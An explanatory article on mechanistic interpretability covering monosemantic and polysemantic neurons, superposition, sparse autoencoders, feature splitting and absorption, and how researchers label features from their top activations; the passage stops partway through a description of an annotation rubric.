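# Monosemanticity and the labelling of features in neural networks: how interpretable units are identified, and what happens when a model labels itself

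## Neurons, features and why one unit can respond to many things

A part of an artificial neural network is monosemantic if it responds to one concept, such as a dog's head in a picture or Arabic script in a text. It is polysemantic if it responds to several concepts that seem unrelated. The distinction matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by analysing its internal computation. If every part had one meaning, a researcher could understand that computation one part at a time.

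A unit in a neural network can be either a neuron or a learned feature. Researchers usually decide what a unit responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most and writing a short description, or label. Language models now write most of these labels, and sometimes a model labels its own units. Whether this makes networks look more interpretable than they are depends partly on which kind of unit is being labelled.

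### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer then produces one list of numbers per token. In the layers discussed here, each number in the list is the output of one neuron. The neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice of function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights and biases, and the network's designers don't choose what each neuron responds to.

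A layer of 512 neurons describes each token with 512 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about generating images that excite chosen parts of a vision network, defines activation space as all possible combinations of neuron activations. Each neuron is one axis of that space. A direction is any weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.8 of one plus 0.6 of another, and a single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Directions other than the axes can also carry meaning. In one of the article's examples, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a direction whose generated images showed black-and-white mosaics.

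Much of the field rests on the conjecture that networks represent concepts as directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) express this simply in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If several features are present in an input with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the layer's activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$. Here "feature" means both a property of the input and the direction that represents it.

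A ReLU is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron in a layer separately. This makes the neurons' own axes special, so training is somewhat more likely to align features with them. In a word embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a word, no such function acts on the separate entries. If we scrambled the embedding's axes with any invertible transformation and undid the scrambling in the next set of weights, the network would behave identically.

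Some neurons do align with a single feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves at a particular orientation. When the researchers rotated an image, the neuron for one orientation gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation became active. They could also use their understanding of curve detection to set a neuron's weights by hand and largely reproduce its behaviour.

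### A neuron for cats and cars

Other neurons in the same network are harder to explain. The best-known is unit 55 in layer mixed4e. *Feature Visualization* studied it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, with an added term that pushed the images to differ from one another. The images showed cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Olah and colleagues later described the neuron as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

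The neuron appears to respond to cats and cars separately, rather than to a trait they share, such as a sleek curve. The generated images contain recognisable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. A neuron can respond to varied images without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to dog heads seen from any angle, and although a head in profile looks quite unlike one from the front, both are dog heads.

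Language models have such neurons as well. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic studied a very small model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of these neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

Connections between neurons are hard to interpret when each neuron has several meanings. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and Olah and colleagues point out that one cannot consider them separately.

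### Superposition

An early clue to the cause came from InceptionV1. In one layer, Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector, which responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. They expected another in the next layer, but found the car feature spread over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. They named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture.

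A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network that assigns features to almost perpendicular directions can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons. However, the features interfere with each other, because each active feature also produces a small signal along the directions of the others.

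Two features can share one dimension with little error if both are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which each feature is independently present (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise absent (0). The network stores the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$, and reads the first feature back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first is present, $h = 1$, and if only the second is present, $h = -1$; the readout is correct in both cases. It fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero and are both read as absent. That happens with probability $p^2$ and produces an error of 1 on each feature, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. If the network instead gave the whole dimension to the first feature and always read the second as absent, the expected squared error would be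 $p$. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. For features present one time in a hundred, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without, a fiftyfold difference. The ReLU is essential, since a purely linear readout of $h$ never recovers more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that such arrangements arise during training without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress artificial data with five features of unequal importance into two dimensions, then recover the original values. When the features were always present, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%,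 it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon also shows how polysemantic neurons arise. Its five feature directions lie in a plane, so no choice of two axes can give each feature its own. Even if one axis runs exactly along one feature, the two neighbouring features, 72 degrees away on either side, register on it at about 0.31 of their strength. This overlap is tolerable when features are rare, because they are then seldom active at the same time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

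These were toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how much would carry over to real ones. The account remains the most influential, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model it explains.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models with activations so sparse that only one neuron was active at a time, which left no room for features to share a set of neurons, and found that individual neurons still responded to multiple features.

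They explain the result with a model that has just one neuron. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and that feature determines the next token. The model predicts the token only from whether the neuron fires. Its score is the cross-entropy loss, the standard training objective for language models, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over inputs. Lower is better, and a model with no neuron, guessing evenly among the four tokens, would score $\ln 4$, about 1.39.

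Suppose the neuron fires only on A, as a monosemantic neuron should. On the quarter of inputs that contain A, the model predicts perfectly and the loss is zero. On the other three quarters it must spread its guess over three tokens, for a loss of $\ln 3$ each time:

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

Now suppose it fires on both A and B. Whether it fires or not, two candidates remain, and the model gives each a probability of one half:

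$$\tfrac12 \ln 2 + \tfrac12 \ln 2 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The polysemantic neuron conveys more information. It can output only yes or no, and that output is most informative when both answers are equally likely. The pairing is arbitrary because firing on A and C would be equally informative. The two things that share the neuron therefore don't need to have anything in common, which is how polysemantic neurons look from outside. Unlike in superposition, no later layer could recover the distinction between A and B.

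The result depends on the loss function. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks on squared error, which penalises the squared distance between output and target. Each network had 1,024 neurons and had to recover 512 features from a 64-dimensional mixture. Changing only the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights) produced networks with the same loss but very different internal structure. Some were mostly polysemantic, but in the most monosemantic network, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. In that setting, polysemanticity depended partly on which solution training happened to reach. Language models, however, train on cross-entropy, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes of architecture could not make them fully monosemantic, so they left the model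 as it was and looked for better units inside it after training.

### The sparse autoencoder

They used a sparse autoencoder, which other groups were also trying in 2023. It is a second, small network trained to convert the activations of the model under study into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and to rebuild the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature.

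The first half, the encoder, computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of $n$ neuron activations on one token, with $n = 512$. The vector $\mathbf{b}_d$ is a learned baseline of $n$ numbers, which the encoder first subtracts from $\mathbf{x}$. The matrix $W_e$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and row $i$ holds the weights that feature $i$ applies to the neuron activations. The vector $\mathbf{b}_e$ holds one bias per feature, and a negative bias keeps a feature at zero until its weighted sum is large enough. The output $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of $m$ feature activations. Bricken and colleagues tried values of $m$ from 512 to 131,072 and focused on a run with 4,096, or eight features per neuron.

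The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

The hat on $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ marks it as a reconstruction. The matrix $W_d$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and column $i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in activation space. The equation therefore describes each activation vector as the baseline plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss small:

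$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

$X$ is the set of activation vectors used for training, and $|X|$ is the number of vectors, about 8 billion here. The first term is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. In the second term, $\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the feature activations, which are never negative, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of that sum. Every column of $W_d$ must have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to match.

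The penalty on total activation was meant to give each feature a single meaning. With more features than neurons, there are infinitely many ways to write the same activation vector as a sum of directions, and many that reconstruct it well make no sense to a person. Suppose a cat produces an activation vector of length one, and a car produces another at right angles to it. With one feature for cats and one for cars, the penalty for a cat is 1. With a "cat plus car" feature and a "cat minus car" feature, reconstructing the cat takes both, each at about 0.71, so the penalty rises to 1.41. When concepts are rare and mostly appear separately, giving each its own feature results in a lower penalty.

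The same penalty can fail to separate concepts that occur together. If cats and cars always appeared together, the penalty would be 2 for two separate features and 1.41 for one merged feature, so merging them would lower the penalty. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) develops this into a general theory in which frequent co-occurrence of concepts makes an autoencoder's own features polysemantic.

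Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods of sparse decomposition before choosing the autoencoder, for two reasons. It handles very large datasets easily, which they thought necessary for a model trained on a large and varied body of text. It is also about as powerful as a layer of the model itself, and they worried that stronger methods might find features the model could not use. As a side benefit, they noted, training the autoencoder on squared error avoids the incentive in the four-token example.

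Most of the features the researchers obtained did not correspond to single neurons. One feature that responds to Arabic script has weights with an absolute value of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. When the researchers searched for neurons with Arabic among their 20 most activating examples, they found only one neuron, and only one of its 20 examples was Arabic.

Less than eight months later, in May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized product. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), they trained autoencoders with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample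 of 10 million tokens.

A low loss means that the autoencoder reconstructs its input faithfully from few active features, but not that each feature has one meaning, because no term in the loss measures meaning. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time looking for an easily measured quantity that would show whether the autoencoder was working. Their first candidate, based on the total information in the autoencoder and its data, did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed. They ended up relying on several indicators, including their own manual inspection of the features.

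## What it means for a unit to have one meaning

Researchers have to decide after training whether a unit has one meaning or several. The usual criterion, one concept per unit, leaves much unspecified.

### Defining monosemanticity

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts. Its examples include "a dog", "the colour red" and "words of praise". The word "bank" can stand for two concepts, a financial institution and the side of a river, and the surrounding sentence shows which one is present.

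Their definition of a polysemantic neuron builds on this and uses $n^{t}(x)$, the neuron's activation at token position $t$ of a text $x$. The neuron is polysemantic if there are two distinct concepts, one occurring at position $t_1$ of a text $x_1$ and the other at position $t_2$ of a text $x_2$, such that $n^{t_1}(x_1)$ and $n^{t_2}(x_2)$ are both large, and changing these activations alters the model's behaviour in ways associated with both concepts. A neuron for "blue", by contrast, would be strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering its activation would move the model's output towards or away from blue things.

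Two probabilities make this easier to check. Pick a concept $c$ and a threshold $\tau$ above which the unit, with activation $a$, counts as active:

$$\text{specificity} = P(c \text{ present} \mid a > \tau), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(a > \tau \mid c \text{ present})$$

The ideal "blue" neuron scores 1 on both specificity (it is active only on "blue") and sensitivity (it is active on every occurrence of "blue"). The claim that a unit has one meaning is mainly about specificity. A unit that is active only on "blue" but misses half of its occurrences still has one meaning, although it would mislead anyone who used it to find every mention of the colour.

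To apply these definitions, a researcher has to decide which concepts to admit, how finely to divide them, how weak an activation can be and still count, and whether to judge the unit by the inputs that activate it or by its effect on the output.

The claim that a unit has one meaning is empty if any concept is allowed. The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 has perfect specificity for "cat face, cat leg or front of a car", and every unit has perfect specificity for "whatever activates this unit". Requiring concepts to be distinct and reusable is sensible, but it doesn't provide a test for telling a real concept from a list joined by "or". If concepts are very fine, hardly any unit has only one meaning. InceptionV1's dog-head neuron, for example, responds to many breeds, so it has many meanings if each breed counts as a separate concept. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as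 an Interpretable Basis*, acknowledge that the label "monosemantic" can depend on what counts as a single concept.

Whether a neuron seems to have one meaning also depends on the texts a researcher runs through the model, since the neuron may have a second meaning that never appears in them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Tigges and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asked which documents their results were based on and suggested trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself.

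### How weak an activation still counts

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a language-model neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, on stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the era. A neuron for Donald Trump similarly activates on people connected with him and on MAGA hats. The Titanic neuron has one meaning if only strong activations are counted, but if weaker ones are included it has a cluster of related meanings, and a grader who divides concepts finely would call it polysemantic.

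There is no standard way to set the threshold. Researchers can keep a top percentile, such as the top 1% of a neuron's activations, or everything above a fraction of its strongest activation, such as half. The two methods can make the same neuron look very different. If a neuron is strongly active on one token in 10,000, the top 1% contains 99 weaker activations for every strong one, which makes the neuron look diffuse. A cutoff at half the strongest activation would exclude most of the weaker ones. Cammarata prefers to base the threshold on each neuron's natural range, and suspects that percentiles are more common because they are easier to think about.

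One reason to disregard weak activations would be that the model barely uses them. Tigges and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts language model. Each layer of such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and only some of them run on each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

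That result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or 14,000, while the largest needed 21.5%, or 286,000. A cut-off that removes little of importance from one model can therefore remove a good deal from another, so weak activations are not always safe to ignore.

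### Neurons that grow into new meanings

The hardest case for the definition is a neuron whose meanings are related in a chain. Cammarata followed neurons through training and found one that detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new meanings from earlier ones, much as a tree branch sprouts smaller branches.

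Each step makes sense given the one before, but a chain of such steps can still connect unrelated concepts, such as the letters "iy" and the idea of doing one's own repairs. Under a strict reading of the definition, such a neuron is polysemantic. Cammarata thinks this classification matters little and that it is more important to ask why concepts share a neuron.

Superposition and recursive generalization differ on whether knowing one of a neuron's meanings helps in guessing the rest. Under superposition it helps little, because many other groupings of features would have worked nearly as well. If the neuron instead acquired its meanings by extending earlier ones, as in recursive generalization, each meaning is a clue to the others.

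Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now rejects its main example of superposition, the car feature spread across dog neurons. The researchers had assumed that later neurons recover the car feature from the combination, but Cammarata objects that none does. The team showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of none published since. Cammarata's essay attributes the incoherent late layers of InceptionV1 to architectural problems, made worse by weak tools. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in the network's size or training data, nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

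Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts together, the small versions should have had more arbitrary mixtures, but they did not.

These are serious objections to the evidence from InceptionV1. They don't affect the toy networks in which Elhage and colleagues watched superposition arise, but they weaken the case that neurons in real networks resemble those in the toy ones. The positive case for recursive generalization is less secure, since a motivated reader can find a link between almost any two things. Watching a neuron acquire its meanings in order is better evidence than noticing a link afterwards, but Cammarata's essay, presented as a working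 hypothesis, relies heavily on individual cases.

Both accounts could be right about different parts of a network. Each layer of a language model reads from, and adds to, a running list of numbers called the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for it is much greater, but not in the neurons. This is partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, many neurons could have close to one meaning each, while separating directions in the stream would still require something like an autoencoder.

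### Reading meaning from the output

The next word, "boat", explained some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations. Cammarata's tool had missed this because it analysed only the text before the activation.

A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is a starker example of the same problem. It activates on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that it contributes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

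The output side is simpler than the input side because of how a neuron is built. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, $w$, to the residual stream, so the input affects only the amount. In models like Llama the activation can be negative, and the neuron then adds a multiple of $-w$, as the John neuron does, so Cammarata assesses the two signs, or poles, of a neuron separately.

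To read what such a vector stands for, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced this technique to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a study of how models represent mathematics, sets out its construction. Let $h_\ell$ be the state of the residual stream at some token after layer $\ell$. Replace it with an arbitrary vector $x$, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and record the final state at the same token or a later one. This defines a function $F$ from $x$ to the final state. Its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, gives the change in each entry of the final state for a small change in each entry of $x$. Averaging it over many texts, and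 over all pairs of a token and the same or a later token, gives the lens:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\bigg|_{x = h_\ell}\right)$$

A small addition $w$ at layer $\ell$ therefore changes the final state by about $J_\ell\, w$ on average. The model scores each token $v$ by taking the inner product of the final state with a learned vector $W_U[v]$, so $W_U[v] \cdot J_\ell\, w$ estimates how much the neuron raises the score of $v$. The tokens with the highest values serve as a readout of the neuron's output.

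Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

The result does not mean that 99% of neurons are monosemantic in the ordinary sense. The John neuron contributes one concept, but anyone reading the texts that activate it would count at least two. Under the definition from Barez and colleagues, the neuron is polysemantic if the concepts are a piece of software and a saint, but monosemantic if the concept is "the next word is John". The lens also reads outputs as single tokens, so concepts with longer names are harder to see, and *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* reports results for those separately. Because the lens is an average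 over texts, it can also miss an effect that a neuron has only in particular contexts.

Even so, the output readings are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both what activates them and what they contribute, and found that these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods did.

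Tigges and colleagues combine the two sides by tracing, for each context in which a neuron is active, the earlier neurons that drive it and the later neurons that use its output. They then group contexts with similar circuits into "modes", so two texts about different subjects can belong together if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had one mode, or one that far outweighed the others in its causal effect. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and give the example of a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode.

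### Splitting and absorption

Researchers also choose how many learned features there are, and this changes what each one responds to. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small autoencoder is replaced by several narrower features in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues saw this in Claude 3 Sonnet, where a smaller autoencoder had a broad San Francisco feature and the largest had separate features for places such as Alcatraz and the Presidio.

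Splitting can leave a feature with arbitrary gaps, a problem known as absorption. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders of increasing size on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. In each autoencoder, they looked for a feature that detects words beginning with "a". The table shows that feature's sensitivity for four groups of such words.

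| Features in the autoencoder | "ah…" words | "ab…" words | "ap…" words | "as…" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, the "a" feature misses most words that begin with "ab", "ap" or "as". Other features are active on those words instead, including one that is active on 89% of "ap" words and on almost none of the words in the other three groups.

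The pressure towards few active features explains why this happens. Let $d_p$ be the direction for a parent concept, "begins with a", and $d_c$ the direction for a child concept, "begins with ap", with strengths $z_p$ and $z_c$. The same vector can be written in two ways:

$$z_p\, d_p + z_c\, d_c = (z_p - z_c)\, d_p + z_c\,(d_c + d_p)$$

Both concepts are present on the word "apple". If they have equal strength, the parent's coefficient on the right-hand side is zero. The autoencoder can then reconstruct the word with one active feature, whose direction combines parent and child, instead of the two needed on the left-hand side. Reconstruction is just as good and the representation is sparser, so training favours the version with the gap. The directions Peng and colleagues found fit this account, since the "ap" feature in the middle autoencoder was mostly the child direction with a smaller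 amount of the parent.

A feature with such gaps can look perfectly monosemantic. Every word that activates it may begin with "a", so its specificity is perfect and a reader would label it "words beginning with a". It actually detects something closer to "words beginning with a, except most of those beginning with ab, ap or as", which nobody would list as a concept. Using the feature to check whether the model had detected an initial "a" would give the wrong answer for most words beginning with ab, ap or as, and only a test of sensitivity would reveal the problem.

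An autoencoder that is too small can also produce features with several meanings. In one with 4,096 features, Peng and colleagues found a single feature for the word "transform", electrical transformers, geometric transformations and the Transformers franchise. The shared spelling doesn't fully explain this, because the feature was also active on a question that never used the word but mentioned Autobots and Decepticons, characters in the franchise. In the autoencoder with 131,072 features, these meanings had largely separate features.

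### Whether there is a correct grain

If features kept splitting as autoencoders grew, the number of meanings would depend on the size of the autoencoder, and we would learn little about the model itself from finding that a unit has one meaning. The strong feature hypothesis implies that the number is definite. It holds that a network's entire computation breaks down into directions, each standing for a concept that people can understand in isolation, so a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely. There is a lot of evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent many concepts as directions. The strong version doesn't follow from that evidence, because a network could have many clean features even if large parts of its computation don't break down this way.

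It is hard to say what counts as one meaning, partly because everyday concepts have no natural smallest size. "Dog" can be a single concept or a collection of breeds, and nothing about dogs determines which of these a network should represent. Networks can also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents ten colours and ten shapes separately, and represents a coloured shape by combining a colour with a shape. Twenty features describe this model correctly, but a large autoencoder might learn a hundred, one for every combination. Each of the hundred would be monosemantic, but together they would give a worse account of how the model works. At the extreme, an autoencoder could have a perfectly specific feature for every training example, and these features would explain nothing about how the model works.

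Peng and colleagues argue that there is a correct set of features, which they call atomic. They formalize the conjecture that networks represent concepts as directions. In their version, a model's representation of a text is a sum of directions drawn from a set of $M$, each multiplied by a non-negative strength, and at most $K$ of the $M$ features are active on any text. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable, and that the active features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these conditions, they prove that no comparable set of directions can describe every text with fewer than $K$ active features, and that any set with fewer than $M$ directions must use at least $2K$ on some texts. They also prove that the atomic set is the only set of exactly $M$ directions that can describe every text with at most $K$ active.

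They give an analogy with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". That person would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree standing alone. This vocabulary has as many words as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", but it makes descriptions longer.

The proof rules out the catalogue of coloured shapes only if a colour and a shape can each be present to any degree, because a single direction per combination then can't reproduce every mixture of the two. The theorem does not apply when both are always either fully present or absent, and a single direction per combination can reproduce every mixture in that case.

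A second theorem concerns autoencoders too small to hold every atomic feature. They should still recover the commonest ones. If $p_i$ is the probability that feature $i$ is active, an autoencoder with $m$ features and a suitable limit on how many can be active recovers that feature whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant and $T(m)$ is the sum of the probabilities of all features rarer than the $m$-th most common. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and more features meet the condition.

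Peng and colleagues drew three predictions from this and tested them on embedding models from Google and Nvidia. The first was that many features of a small autoencoder would reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features did, counting two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The second was that autoencoders trained on different data would share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most.

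The remaining prediction was that a broad feature lost to splitting as autoencoders grow should return, alongside the narrow ones, once they are large enough. The "a" feature in the table does this. Across hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and species, the autoencoders recovered concepts best at the two largest sizes, 65,536 and 131,072 features. When the researchers let the smaller autoencoders use as many active features as the largest, the "a" feature no longer disappeared. They concluded that splitting may come mainly from limiting active features too strictly, which would make it an artifact of the autoencoder's settings rather than a property of the model.

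These results are good evidence against the view that features become narrower without end, but they don't establish a single correct level of detail. The largest autoencoder had features for food, potatoes and hash browns, so on this theory "dog" and "greyhound" could both be atomic. The results are also far from establishing the strong feature hypothesis, since around 30% of the directions did not persist and many had no match across datasets. Stability across autoencoders doesn't guarantee meaning either, because two autoencoders with the same objective could share the same error. The tests covered only the embeddings these models produce, and Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next step. They also point out that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the assumption behind it.

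### One meaning without a word for it

Even if a model has a correct set of features, people may not be able to understand all of them. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that are coherent and reusable within a network but have no natural human description. A unit might, for instance, count the steps a model has completed in some internal procedure. It would have one meaning, but the texts that activate it might share nothing that a reader could see. Barez and colleagues call such concepts underexplored, since most research looks for ones that people readily recognise.

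A model may also need more than one feature to represent a single quantity, such as temperature. In a one-layer language model like the one Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's activation $a$ multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of two next tokens by $e^{a(l_1 - l_2)}$, where $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the feature's fixed effects on the two tokens' scores. As $a$ increases, this ratio can only rise or only fall. A feature that simply tracks temperature therefore cannot make "mild" more likely than "windy" as the temperature rises and then less likely again as it rises further. The model could use two features together to do this, but neither could be fully understood alone.

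Conversely, a polysemantic unit can be easy to describe. The label "cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars" is clear, and someone could use it to predict much of the neuron's behaviour. Testing whether people can describe a unit therefore does not establish whether it has one meaning.

Peng and colleagues suggest that so many features make sense to people because people and models face a similar pressure to describe the world with few concepts at a time, and so arrive at many of the same ones. They compare this with the way nearly all human languages have words for rivers, knees and the colour red. This is a hypothesis, and it gives no reason to expect every concept a model uses to have a human name.

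## Labelling a unit from the inputs that activate it most

Most labels start from a unit's top activations, the inputs on which it is most active. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which proposes labelling features from their directions alone, describes this bottom-up method as one of two main approaches to interpreting features. The other, top-down approach starts from a concept and searches for features whose activations correlate with it. This approach suits someone who already knows what to look for, but it depends on people thinking of the right concepts and doesn't cover every feature in an autoencoder.

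### From activations to a label

To find the top activations, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text and records the unit's activation on every token. A program ranks the tokens by activation and shows the highest-ranked ones with some surrounding text. The researcher reads perhaps 10 or 20 of these passages, looks for what they have in common and proposes a label.

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is easy to label. The examples that activate it most strongly include a passage about a traveller hurrying to see the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset and a line of dialogue containing only the bridge's name. The researchers labelled it as a feature for descriptions of the bridge or references to it.

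At this point the label is a guess based on a few passages. The researcher still has to check it against weaker activations and new text, which can include passages written to distinguish between competing labels. For example, another Sonnet feature was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in some Python code. It might have been responding to mistakes in Python, typing errors in general, or something broader. Templeton and colleagues tried the same mistake in two other programming languages, and the feature was active there too. It was not active on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general detector of typing errors. But it was active on division by zero, which involves no misspelling. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code.

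Fresh text can also show that a label is too precise. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested five features whose descriptions covered different aspects of coffee. The researchers wrote a set of phrases for each description and measured every feature's activation on all of them. If the descriptions were right, each feature should have been most active on its own set, even with some overlap. Instead, all five were active on every set, and none was clearly most active on its own.

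### What the top of the ranking leaves out

The top activations are a tiny fraction of a unit's activations. If a unit is active on one token in 10,000, a text of 100 million tokens contains 10,000 activations, and a researcher who reads the top 20 has seen 0.2% of them. These 20 are also the least typical, because they are the most extreme.

Reading only the strongest activations can completely hide a second meaning. Suppose a unit has 10,000 activations, half on text about cats and half on text about cars. The activations average 5 for cats and 4 for cars, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 20 strongest will then lie above about 6.3, which is 2.7 standard deviations above the cat average and 4.7 above the car average. About 20 of the 5,000 cat tokens reach that level, but the chance that even one of the 5,000 car tokens does is below 1%. Anyone reading only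 the top 20 would therefore label this a cat unit.

Bricken and colleagues thought that their own earlier work had relied too heavily on the strongest examples, and that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged this way. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, they therefore divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum activation, into 11 equal intervals and sampled uniformly from them. An annotator formed one interpretation of the unit from all its intervals, and then scored individual intervals against it. The interpretation also had to fit the unit's output, meaning the tokens that it makes more likely to come next. The scores came from this rubric:

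| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
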